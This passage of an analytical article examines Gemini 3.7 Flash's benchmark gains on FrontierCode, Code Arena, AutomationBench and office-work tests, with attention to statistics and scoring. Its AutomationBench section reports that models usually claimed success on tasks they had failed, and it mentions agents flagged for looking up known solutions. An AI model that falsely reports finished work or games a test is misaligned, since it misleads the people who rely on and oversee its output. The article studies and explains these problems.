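The pass rates would answer this question, but Google DeepMind's model card and Cognition's launch-day post about 3.7 Flash give only scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which republishes Cognition's results, mentions a pass rate but doesn't report it.

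Still, the last row is unlikely. Quality alone could explain the gain only if 3.6 Flash's passing patches averaged 79% or less, well below the 92% and 93% of the two models for which Cognition gave both figures. If 3.6 Flash was also at 92%, perfect quality would have raised its score by only 3 points, to 37.4%. The other 6 points would have to come from more patches clearing the blockers. This is only an estimate, because those two models' figures are for Extended, and quality may be lower on the harder tasks in Main.

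Even a known pass rate wouldn't fully explain the gain, because blockers cover both broken code and code that works but is written the wrong way. 3.7 Flash may fix more bugs than 3.6 Flash, or it may fix the same bugs while touching fewer files. Cognition's *Gemini 3.7 Flash is now available in Devin* (2026) weakly supports the second explanation. It says that on narrow refactors (changes to how code is organized that don't alter its behavior), the model "delivers minimal diffs that match repo conventions", which would help with both scope and style. But Cognition was selling discounted access to the model in the same post, and it didn't say how 3.6 Flash compared.

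The gain is also less certain than the one on DeepSWE. For scores between 0 and 100%, the formula from the previous section gives an upper limit on the standard error, about 5.0 points for 3.7 Flash and 4.8 for 3.6 Flash. The limit for the difference is 6.9 points. At that limit, the gain is only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Pairing the results by task would again reduce the uncertainty. If the two models' scores across tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 4.9 points and the gain is 1.9 standard errors. 3.7 Flash is probably better at these tasks, but a true gain of 3 points or 15 would not be surprising.

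When someone on Hacker News asked why Cognition's charts had no error bars, swyx answered that each task has 20 to 40 criteria, which makes the benchmark larger than the number of tasks suggests. But 30 criteria on one task provide far less evidence than 30 independent tests would, because a patch that fails a single blocker loses credit for everything else.

In the same thread, swyx called the reported number "pass@5", but the published scores are almost certainly averages. Lu and colleagues describe an average over five runs, and Epoch AI calls it "mean@5". Pass@5 usually means the share of tasks a model solves at least once in five attempts, so the calendar task would count as fully solved under that metric.

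### Who ran the models

Google doesn't say in its model card who ran this benchmark or which harness they used. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* draws on the data file behind Cognition's leaderboard, which in October listed Gemini 3.6 Flash at 34.4%. Cognition measured that score at the medium thinking level in a harness called chisel. Google reports the same score for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so its figure very probably came from Cognition.

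LLM Reference lists no tester or harness for 3.7 Flash's 43.6%, only the date of Google's launch. But Cognition evidently tested the model before its release, because its launch-day post charts 3.7 Flash's scores and costs on Extended at different levels of reasoning. The tasks are also private. Google may have had some part in the run, since Lu and colleagues offered to open the evaluation to model developers, but the simplest explanation is that Cognition also produced the 43.6%. It probably used chisel, as it did for both 3.6 and 3.8 Flash. The FrontierCode gain is therefore better supported than the DeepSWE gain in one respect, since the company that measured it doesn't make Gemini, though it does sell it to Devin's users.

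Cognition runs each model at every available reasoning level and reports the best result. 3.6 Flash scored best at medium, so extra reasoning at high didn't raise its score. Commenters on Hacker News objected to this practice because the highest of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one, and a model with more levels has more chances. With 500 attempts per level, the effect is small here. It could add about two points to each Gemini score, and if anything it favors 3.6 Flash, which has four levels to 3.7 Flash's three.

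The result for the next model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, casts slight doubt on 3.7 Flash's 43.6%. Cognition measured 3.8 Flash at 41.2% on Main, 2.4 points lower, even though it did much better than 3.7 Flash on DeepSWE. Random variation between runs could explain the gap. 3.7 Flash may also have run in a more favorable setup, or 3.8 Flash may have improved at long tasks without writing more acceptable code.

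### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

FrontierCode has changed twice since June. At the end of June, Cognition's *Claude Sonnet 5 is now available in Devin* (2026) warned that "coming adjustments" might change the rankings, and version 1.1 was in use by late July.

The best-documented change in version 1.1 concerns the internet. Unlike DeepSWE, FrontierCode lets agents go online, for instance to read a library's documentation. Because the tasks come from real public projects, the finished code may be online even though Cognition's grading criteria are not. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, warns that agents with open internet access can find the known fix in such projects, and that this changes what a score means. According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 allows legitimate internet use but gives zero to any run flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution.

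Part of 3.7 Flash's gain could come from breaking this rule less often than 3.6 Flash did, because the average counts a run that looked up the answer as zero, the same as a run that failed a test. Cognition hasn't published the number of flagged runs for either Gemini model.

The new version also seems to be easier, or at least more generous. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on Extended at launch and 59.6% on version 1.1, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. A rule that only takes points away couldn't have caused that rise, so Cognition must have changed something else, perhaps the criteria or the harness. 3.6 Flash's 34.4% therefore doesn't show that it equals Opus 4.8, which led Main in June with 34.3%. The scores for 3.6 and 3.7 Flash are comparable because both are for version 1.1.

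Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to FrontierCode 2.0, which Epoch AI lists as a separate benchmark. The change probably came after 13 October, when Cognition still quoted version 1.1 in announcing support for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.7 Flash appears to have no published 2.0 score, and Google's redirect of 8 October makes one unlikely.

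## Web development judged by votes: Code Arena

Code Arena ranks models by how well they build websites and web apps. People ask for an app, try two versions of it and vote for the one they prefer. Unlike FrontierCode, where maintainers wrote down what makes a patch acceptable, Code Arena has no list of criteria for each task. At launch, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rating of 1588, 50 points above 3.6 Flash.

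The company Arena, formerly LMArena, opened this ranking as WebDev Arena in December 2024 and rebuilt it as Code Arena in November 2025. Google uses the old name in its announcement, and Google DeepMind uses the new one in the model card. Google Cloud uses "LMArena WebDev" in a developer guide, with slightly different ratings of 1592 and 1532. All three names almost certainly refer to the rebuilt ranking, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that 3.7 Flash joined Code Arena on its release day.

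### From a prompt to a rating

Arena's published requests include one for a copy of the Windows 95 desktop, with draggable windows, a start menu and a taskbar with a clock. Arena gives a request like this to two models and hides their names. Each model plans the work, then creates and edits files with tools, so the ranking measures some agent skills as well as the ability to write a page of code. The user can drag the windows and open the start menu in both running apps before voting.

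According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, voters consider whether an app works, is easy to use and matches the request, as well as how it looks. For LMArena's text ranking, according to Contrary Research, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and ignores any votes cast after that.

Voters don't give numerical scores, so Arena calculates the ratings from which model beat which. LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, the post about the original ranking, describes the method as the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every AI model has a single strength and that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two models' strengths. The Elo formula given with the headline scores converts that gap into an expected win rate.

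A program then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. This works even for models that nobody has compared directly. Suppose A beats C in 64% of their comparisons and B beats C in 57%. By the formula, A is 100 points above C, and B is 50 points above C. A should therefore be 50 points above B and beat it about 57% of the time.

With real votes, model A might usually beat B, and B might usually beat C, while C usually beats A because C is unusually good at building the games people asked for when those two met. One rating per model can't reproduce all three results, so the published ratings are a compromise.

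### What 50 points mean

With an expected win rate of 57%, excluding ties, 3.7 Flash should win four votes for every three it loses to 3.6 Flash. If voters called a fifth of the comparisons a tie, 3.7 Flash would win about 46 of every 100 comparisons and lose about 34.

That edge is modest enough that someone who tried both models once could easily prefer the older model's app. But it is large for this table, since the three outside models Google chose to include are all within 15 points of 3.6 Flash.

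At the launch, Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, posted a chart of the Flash line's progress over three months, showing 3.5 Flash at a rating of 1506. The line therefore gained 32 points with the July release and 50 with the August one. The total gain of 82 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 62% for 3.7 Flash against 3.5 Flash.

### How certain the gain is

Google gives no confidence interval or number of votes for either rating. *Arena.ai* (2026), a page by the browser maker Tabbit, reports figures from the 5 September leaderboard, three weeks after the launch. 3.7 Flash then had 3,008 votes and a rating of 1587 ± 12. Tabbit warns that it could not recheck its source. It also labels the ±12 a "rank spread", but Arena uses that term for the range of places a model could plausibly hold.

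The figure makes more sense as a 95% interval for the rating. If a model has *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, statistical theory gives an interval of roughly

±680/√*n* points,

which is ±12.4 for 3,008 votes. Arena's own boards roughly fit this formula too. In January, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) had a model with 1,647 votes at ±17, and the formula also gives ±17. In February, Arena (2026) had a model with only 222 votes at ±43 on its board for single-page HTML apps, where the formula gives ±46.

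If the interval for 3.6 Flash was also ±12 points, the interval for the difference is ±√(12² + 12²), or about ±17 points. The true gain would then be between 33 and 67 points, and the expected win rate between 55% and 60%. The 50-point gain is nearly six standard errors, compared with about 2.6 for the gain on DeepSWE. Chance is a much less likely explanation here because thousands of votes are easier to collect than thousands of long programming tasks.

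The interval doesn't account for differences in how Arena ran the models. The changelog lists the new model as "Gemini 3.7 Flash (High)", so Arena ran it at the high thinking level. The changelog has no entry for 3.6 Flash, and Google doesn't give that model's level either. If Arena ran 3.6 Flash at medium, the default, some of the 50 points may come from more reasoning per request.

### The ratings after launch

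The ratings of Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash barely changed. 0dev's *Gemini 3.6 Flash Rises to #12 on Frontend Code Arena Benchmark* lists 3.6 Flash at 1537 when it joined the ranking in July, one point below the figure Google used in August. The launch rating for 3.5 Flash comes from an Arena post that traeai's *Gemini 3.5 Flash 在 Text and Code Arena* reproduces.

| Model | Rating at launch | Later rating |
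|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1507 (May) | 1506 (August) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1537 (July) | 1538 (August) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1588 (August) | 1587 (September) |

This stability is partly expected, because each later rating includes the votes behind the earlier one. Still, a badly wrong launch rating would probably have moved by more than a point.

Ranks are a poor guide to progress compared with ratings. 3.5 Flash fell from 9th place in May to 21st in July, although its rating barely dropped. 3.7 Flash ranked 17th in September with a rating of 1587, lower than the 12th place 3.6 Flash held in July with 1537. The field had grown and improved in the meantime. Arena (2026) listed 90 models and 391,241 votes on 19 June, and by 5 September the board had 126 models and 650,961 votes.

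Tabbit lists the successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, slightly lower on the same September board, at 1567 with 2,727 votes. The 20-point gap is only just larger than the combined uncertainty of about 18 points. It means 3.7 Flash should win 53% of the votes between the two. 3.8 Flash also scored a little lower than 3.7 Flash on FrontierCode, despite its large lead on DeepSWE. Perhaps Google improved 3.8 Flash at long agent tasks but not at the look and feel of small apps.

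### Google's claims about web pages

Google says that 3.7 Flash produces more functional layouts and more complete apps from fewer prompts, and that it follows a reference design closely. The only figure Google gives to support these claims is the Elo gain.

The votes give some support to the claim about functional layouts. In the Windows 95 example, a voter will notice if the start menu doesn't open. But the voter casts a single vote for the whole app, so an app can win it with either better colors or working menus.

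Votes don't directly measure whether users need fewer prompts, because the rating is based on wins rather than the number of messages. The gain is still consistent with that claim, since an app that is more complete after the first request should win more votes and leave its user with less to ask for. A proper test would require letting users continue with each model until they were satisfied, then comparing the number of prompts.

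The evidence is weakest for Google's claim about matching reference designs, which are screenshots, images or full design systems that the user provides. By Arena's count, about 29% of Code Arena's requests ask for something modeled on a known product or website. 3.6 Flash was already relatively good at these, ranking 8th, compared with 12th overall. But a user who asks for a Windows 95 desktop supplies no picture of one, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

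Arena has had a separate ranking for building web pages from images since April 2026, but its changelog doesn't list 3.7 Flash there. The other public evidence is anecdotal. On launch day, a Hacker News user, jjcm, gave several models the same design images for a ramen website and asked for the page in HTML. jjcm thought Claude Opus 5 did best and 3.7 Flash also did well, though Grok 4.6 had caught up with Gemini more than expected. The test didn't include 3.6 Flash, so it can't be used to tell whether 3.7 Flash was an improvement.

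### Looks and hidden faults

Another of Arena's published prompts asks for a cryptocurrency tracker with coin values, small price charts and a pie chart of the user's holdings. Suppose one model builds a plain page with correct figures, and another builds a beautiful page whose pie chart doesn't match the holdings listed beside it. The page with the wrong figures could easily win, because far fewer people would add up the holdings than would notice a missing chart.

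Critics of vote-based rankings often make this point, and it applies even more to faults that never appear on the screen, such as insecure password storage or code that another programmer couldn't maintain. LMArena responds that correctness is only part of software development, and that tests with fixed answers miss how an app feels to use. This is a good reason to have votes as well as tests, but a vote is still not a test of correctness, so Code Arena and DeepSWE work best as complements.

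Arena's text ranking partly corrects for appearance with a method called style control. People tend to prefer longer answers with more headings and bold type, so Arena includes these features when it calculates the ranking and estimates how much each one affects the vote. A model then gets less credit for wins that these features would predict. The PyPI page for *Arena-Rank*, the company's open-source ranking software, lists the method among its advanced examples.

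Arena doesn't mention a style correction in its descriptions of Code Arena. In May 2026 it corrected for two other biases, one toward the model shown on the left and one toward models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. It listed the text, vision, search and document rankings as corrected, but not the code ranking.

It isn't clear that Code Arena should correct for style. Bold type in a chat answer has little to do with whether the answer is right, but a website's appearance is part of what the user asked for, so removing its influence would make the rating a worse measure of which site people want. Without a correction, though, the ratings don't show how much of the 50 points is due to appearance.

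### Private tests before release

Developers can have Arena test unreleased models under code names. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, discussed criticism of Arena's text ranking over this practice. A developer might submit several variants and release the one with the highest rating without disclosing the rest. As with FrontierCode's best-of-several reasoning levels, the top rating would probably be partly due to luck.

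Google does test models this way. In December 2025, TestingCatalog's *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena* reported two Google models on LM Arena under the names Fierce Falcon and Ghost Falcon. In May 2026, TestingCatalog's *Google prepares new upgrades for Gemini Flash model* described an anonymous Flash candidate on the site two weeks before Google released 3.5 Flash.

Google very probably did the same with 3.7 Flash. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that it had tested anonymously before their release, and 3.7 Flash still carried the tag on 5 September 2026. Arena uses the tag, its main safeguard here, to warn readers that the rating may change, and keeps it until enough people have voted since the public release. The number of variants Google tried is unknown.

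Suppose Google submitted ten equally good variants and each got 500 votes. By a rough calculation, each rating would have a standard error of about 15 points, and the highest of the ten would be about 24 points too high on average, which is almost half of the gain over 3.6 Flash.

But if this kind of luck had inflated the rating, another 2,500 votes on the released model would have shrunk the excess to about 4 points, and the rating should have dropped by about 20. It dropped by one point, so such luck probably explains little of the gain, unless most of the 3,008 votes in the September count were cast before the launch.

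If Google chose the variant that Arena's voters liked best, a rating based on fresh votes would correctly measure what those voters like, but people who build web apps for a living may still have different tastes.

### Who chooses the tasks

Visitors to the site choose what the models build. Arena sorted more than 250,000 prompts from five months into seven overlapping categories, including games, dashboards, marketing sites and simulations. Business sites and practical apps are growing as a share of requests, while games and simulations are shrinking.

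An overall rating can hide large differences between these kinds of work. If 3.7 Flash won 65% of its votes against 3.6 Flash on reference-based designs and 54% on everything else, its overall win rate would be about 57%. A company that only builds dashboards would then see less than half the advantage seen by one that builds sites from reference designs.

The technical setup also affects what the ranking measures. Willison noted in *WebDev Arena* that the original version was in effect a test of React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three popular tools for building web apps. It therefore revealed little about how well a model wrote pages without them. Since February 2026, Arena has ranked models separately on single-page HTML and on multi-file React apps.

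Arena accepts much of the criticism about the mix of prompts. It calls a single global leaderboard "less sufficient" now that people ask for such different things, and it publishes a ranking for each category. Those rankings could show where 3.7 Flash improved, but Google reported only the overall rating. Category ratings would also have wider intervals because they are based on fewer votes. In a category with 15% of the prompts, such as simulations, 3.7 Flash would have had about 450 votes by early September and an interval of about ±32 points, too wide to confirm a 20-point gain.

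## Business workflows and documents: AutomationBench, GDP.pdf and GDPval-AA

Google also promotes 3.7 Flash for office work. Its main evidence is AutomationBench, where the score rose from 17.0% to 30.4%. The benchmark comes from Zapier, whose software connects business apps so that a new order in one can trigger an email from another. Zapier first built the test to choose models for its own products, according to *Introducing AutomationBench*.

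In AutomationBench, an agent does an office task in a simulated company, and a program then checks the company's records. Unlike Code Arena, which depends on people's preferences, it uses no human or AI judge.

### A company in a box

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes tasks from sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, spread across 47 simulated apps, including Gmail, Google Sheets, Slack and Salesforce. The agent receives a request in a single message and then works alone.

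The agent reaches the apps through their APIs. Each API has *endpoints*, which are the kinds of request it accepts, such as listing unread emails or changing the status of a sale. There are about 500 endpoints, and the agent has to find the ones it needs. One of its two tools searches the endpoint descriptions by keyword and returns five candidates, and the other sends a request to an endpoint. The agent can take up to 50 steps, though models rarely reach that limit.

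Zapier based the tasks on workflows its customers had tried to automate, including some that led to complaints about its own agents. AI models helped write the tasks, using invented data. Zapier made the easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, similar names and business rules that override each other.

Most of the difficulty comes from this clutter. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, solved 97% of a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, but only 1.5% of the real benchmark. When Shepard and Salimans gave small models hints about which endpoints to call, their scores rose to around 80–100%. So even a weak model can operate the apps, and the hard part is finding the right information and noticing which rule applies.

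### Closing the Meridian deal

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task in which the agent is told that the company has just closed the Meridian Corp Platform Deal. The agent must mark the deal as won, notify the right team, look up the customer's tier, convert currencies if needed, and check for open support problems.

A successful agent would do roughly this:

1. **Find the deal.** The sales database has Platform Deals for Meridian Corp, Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. Only the first is right, and it is worth €120,000.
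2. **Find the tier.** A spreadsheet has two entries for the customer, "Mid-Market" from December and "Enterprise" from January. The newer one applies.
3. **Convert the amount.** Another sheet has exchange rates of 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January. The newer rate gives $156,000.
4. **Find the routing policy.** It is in an email that the request doesn't mention. Notices about Enterprise customers go to the executive team. If the customer has a serious open support case, the escalation team must get one too.
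5. **Check for support cases.** Meridian Corp has none of its own, but its parent company has a critical one, which counts.
6. **Act.** The agent marks the deal as won and sends two emails.

The program then makes six checks. The labels in the second column come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and runs its own version of the benchmark. An *objective* is a condition the agent must make true. A *guardrail* is a condition that is true at the start and that the agent must not break.

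| Check at the end | Type |
|---|---|
| The Meridian Corp deal is marked as won | Objective |
| The executive team has an email with the deal, $156,000 and "Enterprise" | Objective |
| The escalation team has an email with the same details | Objective |
| The sales vice-president has no notice | Guardrail |
| The small-business team has no notice | Guardrail |
| The general sales team has no notice | Guardrail |

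Without the guardrails, an agent could pass by emailing everyone. The program doesn't score the steps an agent takes or what it says about its work, so an agent that updates the deal five times scores the same as one that updates it once.

On Zapier's leaderboard, an agent gets credit for this task only if all six checks pass. An agent that used the old exchange rate would write $132,000 in both emails and score zero, even if it did everything else correctly. The checks compare exact text, so an email with the right meaning can also fail if it is worded differently.

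### What Google's "private set" is

Google's table has the note "Private set" next to AutomationBench. Zapier has published 600 tasks and keeps another 657 secret for its leaderboard. As with FrontierCode, the secret tasks are hard to train on. Because they are secret, Zapier probably ran Google's models itself or helped to run them, and its leaderboard page does include a cost per task for 3.7 Flash.

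Developers can still train models on the public tasks, which Zapier offers as a reinforcement learning environment with the share of checks passed as a possible reward. This is legitimate and could teach useful habits, such as looking for a policy before sending an email. But the private tasks use the same simulated apps and two tools, so training could improve a model's score more than its work in a real company. Shepard and Salimans tried to limit this by giving the private tasks extra kinds of traps. Google hasn't disclosed whether it trained 3.7 Flash on the public tasks.

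### From 112 tasks to 200

Gemini 3.6 Flash completed about 112 of the 657 private tasks, and 3.7 Flash completed about 200. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.4%, or about 88 tasks, according to Google DeepMind's launch-day chart. Most of the Flash line's progress on this benchmark since 3.5 Flash came with the August release of 3.7 Flash.

The gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference, calculated with the formula used for DeepSWE, is about 2.3 points. It is smaller than DeepSWE's because there are nearly six times as many tasks. The gain of 13.4 points is 5.8 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 18 points.

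The best models have since scored much higher on the benchmark. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 9.9%. By December, the highest scores ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

Google wrote in August that the result shows 3.7 Flash can "more effectively complete real-world business workflows". It did do better than 3.6 Flash, but it still failed about seven in ten tasks, so it was too unreliable to run workflows like these unattended.

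This failure rate doesn't carry over directly to ordinary office work. Zapier designed the tasks to be too hard for the models of early 2026, and a typical office request has fewer pitfalls. Scores also depend on the tools provided. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% with the standard pair of tools but 14.3% with only the few ready-made Zapier tools each task required. A company that sets up its agent carefully might see a similar gain.

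Failures are worse when the agent doesn't notice them. Shepard and Salimans found that models usually declared success when they had failed. Claude Opus did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Models often handled only some of the items on a list, then wrote a summary as if they had finished. They also gave up on searches too early, or assumed that data was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet.

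These figures are for older models. If 3.7 Flash were as overconfident as the earlier Gemini model, out of 100 tasks it would complete 30, wrongly report success on 63 and admit failure on about 6. Only one in three of its success reports would be true. Google describes 3.7 Flash as more disciplined, which suggests it may do better, but gives no figure.

### Why Artificial Analysis reports 62.7%

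On launch day, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 62.7% on its own version, AutomationBench-AA, more than twice Google's figure. The two versions differ mainly in scoring, and Artificial Analysis' tasks are no easier. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) says that the company runs Zapier's private set, and both leaderboards count 657 tasks.

Artificial Analysis gives partial credit. If an agent breaks any guardrail, it gets zero for the task. Otherwise it gets the share of objectives it completed. Here is how three agents would score on the Meridian task:

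| What the agent did | Zapier | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Missed the parent company's support case, so sent only one email | 0% | 67% |
| Used the old tier and notified the sales vice-president | 0% | 0% |

A task that passes on Zapier's leaderboard always gets full credit from Artificial Analysis. If 3.7 Flash performed equally well in both runs, 30.4 of its 62.7 points came from tasks it completed, and the other 32.3 came from partial credit on the 69.6% of tasks it failed. The failed tasks would then have earned an average of 46% of full credit, including those that scored zero for breaking guardrails.

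The same calculation for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 42.6% on AutomationBench-AA, gives an average of 34%. So between May and August, Flash seems to have started completing more tasks and getting further on the ones it failed. The comparison is rough because the two organizations ran the models separately and may have used different thinking levels. Artificial Analysis ran 3.7 Flash at the high thinking level.

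Partial credit also makes the progress look smaller. From 3.5 to 3.7 Flash, Zapier's all-or-nothing score more than doubled, while Artificial Analysis's partial-credit score rose by about half. An average task has about 18 checks (nearly 12,000 over 657 tasks), and as on DeepSWE, requiring all of them to pass can turn a small improvement in reliability into a large gain in the score.

Zapier's score is better for a company that wants an agent to finish work on its own. Partial credit is more informative if an employee will complete what the agent leaves undone, although that employee first has to find out what is missing.

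Artificial Analysis also counts how often models break guardrails. At the July launch, every model broke some, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest average, 0.46 violations per task, which was a good sign for the Flash line. But a low count is only meaningful if the model also gets work done. The current *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard lists several small, old models with no violations, most likely because they did almost nothing.

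### Five other tests of office work

Google's table has three more tests in this area, and Artificial Analysis published results on another two. They differ widely in what earns credit, which explains much of the difference between the scores:

| Test | Work | What earns credit | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf | Questions about professional PDFs | Answers that meet every criterion | 22.0% | 34.0% |
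| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal documents | Each criterion met | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Files from 44 occupations | Wins over other models | 1422 Elo | 1525 Elo |
| AA-Briefcase | Projects lasting several weeks | Criteria and wins combined | 963 Elo | 1132 Elo |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Questions about spreadsheets | Five correct answers out of five | Not given | 60% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that 3.7 Flash is nearly three times as good at law as at reading PDFs.

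### Footnotes and exclusions: GDP.pdf

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Surge AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. It has 100 questions that professionals in ten fields wrote about documents from their own work. One question asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The answer is in a table several pages long, but a footnote changes Mastercard's date and moves the company out of the top five. Most models ignored the footnote and produced a fluent list in the wrong order.

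The model gets the question and the PDF but no tools. The expert who wrote the question also wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for the answer, and an AI judge checks the answer against each one separately. The answer passes only if it meets them all. Each model answers every question five times, and the score is the average pass rate.

As with AutomationBench, a model can do much of the work correctly and still score low. Surge AI reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 14% of the questions but met 73% of the criteria. The questions are also unusually hard, because each was included only if at least two leading models had made a serious mistake on it. Garre and colleagues warn that the pass rates therefore don't describe professional document work in general.

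The rise from 22.0% to 34.0% means 12 more correct answers in a typical run. If the results are not paired by question, the gain has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so it is only 1.9 standard errors above zero.

Surge AI's judge is another reason for caution, because it is Gemini 3.5 Flash, an older model from the same family. But it checks narrow factual criteria, which leaves little room for favoring a familiar style, and any such bias would help 3.6 Flash as well. The source of the 34.0% is also unclear. That score would have placed third on a later edition of Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard, where the top score was 35%, but Gemini 3.7 Flash isn't among the leading entries. Perhaps Google ran the test itself, or Surge AI dropped the model after its successor came out.

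### Reports, contracts and long projects

GDPval is OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, a human expert grades the original version by comparing the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The score is how often the model's work matches or beats the professional's.

GDPval-AA is the version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, whose *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure. An agent does each of 220 published tasks with a command line and web access, then submits its files. An AI judge from a panel of three compares the files of two models, without seeing the models' names, and picks the better submission. The results are used to give each model an Elo score, as in Code Arena.

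3.7 Flash gained 103 points, from 1422 to 1525, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64% against 3.6 Flash, compared with 57% in web development. As with Code Arena, the rating doesn't measure how good either model's work is. The judges are also AI models, and they may reward things an employer wouldn't, such as length.

Harvey LAB-AA tests AI agents on legal work. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, supplied 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas, and Artificial Analysis runs them. The agent reads a case's documents and produces work such as a memo or a marked-up contract. AI judges check the result against a long list of criteria.

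In August, the headline score was the share of all criteria met, so a document could miss several and still score well. The rise from 85.1% to 90.7% cut the share of missed criteria by more than a third, from 14.9% to 9.3%. For a task with 55 criteria, the median in the current version of the test, the average number missed would have fallen from about eight to five. For a lawyer, it matters which criteria are missed, because a missed deadline is worse than an unclear heading.

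Artificial Analysis and Harvey have since replaced this score with a headline score that counts only documents that meet every criterion and gives zero to any with a serious invention. Harvey had found that invented facts were a main reason lawyers rejected one thorough answer in favor of another. Because the scoring changed, the 90.7% can't be compared with newer results. It also doesn't show how many of 3.7 Flash's documents a lawyer could have used without changes.

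AA-Briefcase is Artificial Analysis' own test, with 91 tasks from four business projects that each last several weeks. The agent may have to search thousands of files, including chat logs, interviews and spreadsheets, before it writes anything. The agent's rating combines how many criteria its work meets, how good the analysis is, and how professional the result looks.

3.7 Flash gained 169 points here, its largest Elo gain on any of these tests, which the usual formula converts to an expected win rate of 73% against 3.6 Flash. This win rate is harder to interpret than the one for Code Arena, because some of the "wins" come from a program that compares how many criteria two models met. Still, the large gain fits Google's description of a model that puts more effort into planning, since these tasks require the most planning. The test also has slightly less continuity than the name "Briefcase"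 suggests. The agent starts each task without its own work from earlier weeks, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later tasks.

### Right every time: AA-AnalystAgent

In AA-AnalystAgent, also from Artificial Analysis, an agent answers 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents and can write Python code to find the answers. Most answers are a single number or label, such as a total for one region. The agent tries each question five times.

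The headline score is *pass^5*, the share of questions that the model answers correctly on all five attempts. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that are correct. Suppose a model answers one question correctly five times out of five, a second question four times, and a third only once. Its pass@1 is 67%, because 10 of its 15 attempts are correct, but its pass^5 is 33%, because it answers only one of the three questions correctly every time.

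3.7 Flash scored 60%, the highest of any model at the time, by answering 48 of the 80 questions correctly on every attempt. Its pass@1 was therefore at least 60%, and could have been as high as 92% if it got each of the other questions right four times out of five. The score alone doesn't show whether the model reliably solves some kinds of question and can't do others, or can do nearly all of them but makes occasional mistakes.

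Artificial Analysis chose this measure because an analyst's answers are only useful if nobody has to recheck them. That seems right for a figure that goes straight into a budget, but it is too strict for someone who can run the agent three times and check more closely when the answers differ. Artificial Analysis didn't report a score for 3.6 Flash at launch, so the 60% is evidence of the new model's ability but not of a gain over 3.6 Flash.

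### What the tests leave out of office work

The simulated apps in AutomationBench require no login, and the agent can read and change anything in them. A real company would restrict who can see salaries or approve a payment, and an agent would sometimes have to recognize that a task is beyond its permissions. One published AutomationBench task does test a related skill. Two meetings overlap, and an outside partner emails to ask for theirs to take priority, but company policy is to ignore such requests from outsiders. The task's instructions include checking the policy, which makes it easier than handling a real inbox, where nobody points out which document applies.

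The agent tests in this section also can't measure how well a model handles unclear instructions. Google says that 3.7 Flash "clarifies intent when needed", as a good assistant should when a request has two plausible meanings. The tests can't reward this because the agent has nobody to ask, and in AutomationBench an agent that stopped to ask a question would fail. A model that guesses can therefore outscore one that asks at the right moments. Newer benchmarks are designed to cover this. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes ambiguous requests, requests that the agent should refuse because of a policy, and tasks that check for damage to unrelated records.

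Damage of that last kind is easy to miss because test designers can only write guardrails for mistakes they expect. In the Meridian task, an agent might mark the right deal as won and also close one of the two with similar names. None of the six published checks would detect this, since they cover only the right deal and the emails.

The scores also don't reflect how serious a mistake is. Forgetting to notify a team and sending a customer's confidential data to a competitor would each reduce a task's score to zero. If 3.7 Flash made fewer but more serious mistakes than 3.6 Flash, its score would still be higher.

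Most companies would have an employee check an agent's work, which limits the harm but takes time. Surge AI describes an insurance example in which models placed a house inside a hailstorm's path although the map showed it outside. They also missed hail damage visible in the photos, and they presented their conclusions confidently in a neat table. To find such errors, the reviewer has to check the map and the photos, which is much of the original job.

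Suppose a task takes an employee 20 minutes, and a failed attempt by the agent is useless but harmless. With 3.7 Flash's success rate of 30.4%, the agent saves an average of about 6 minutes per task, so it is worth using only if checking its work takes less time than that. With 3.6 Flash's 17.0%, the limit was about 3.4 minutes. The limit would be higher if employees could build on the agent's unfinished work, and lower if its mistakes created more work, such as apologizing for an email it sent.

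## The other scores: terminal work, computer use, science and safety

The rest of the model card's table covers tests of agents that type commands or operate a desktop computer, along with tests of science, charts, video and long texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1 to 14 points higher than 3.6 Flash on most of them and slightly lower on reading charts.

| Test | What the model does | 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | Gain in points | Lost points won back |
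|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates a desktop computer | 33.8% | 47.9% | 14.1 | 21% |
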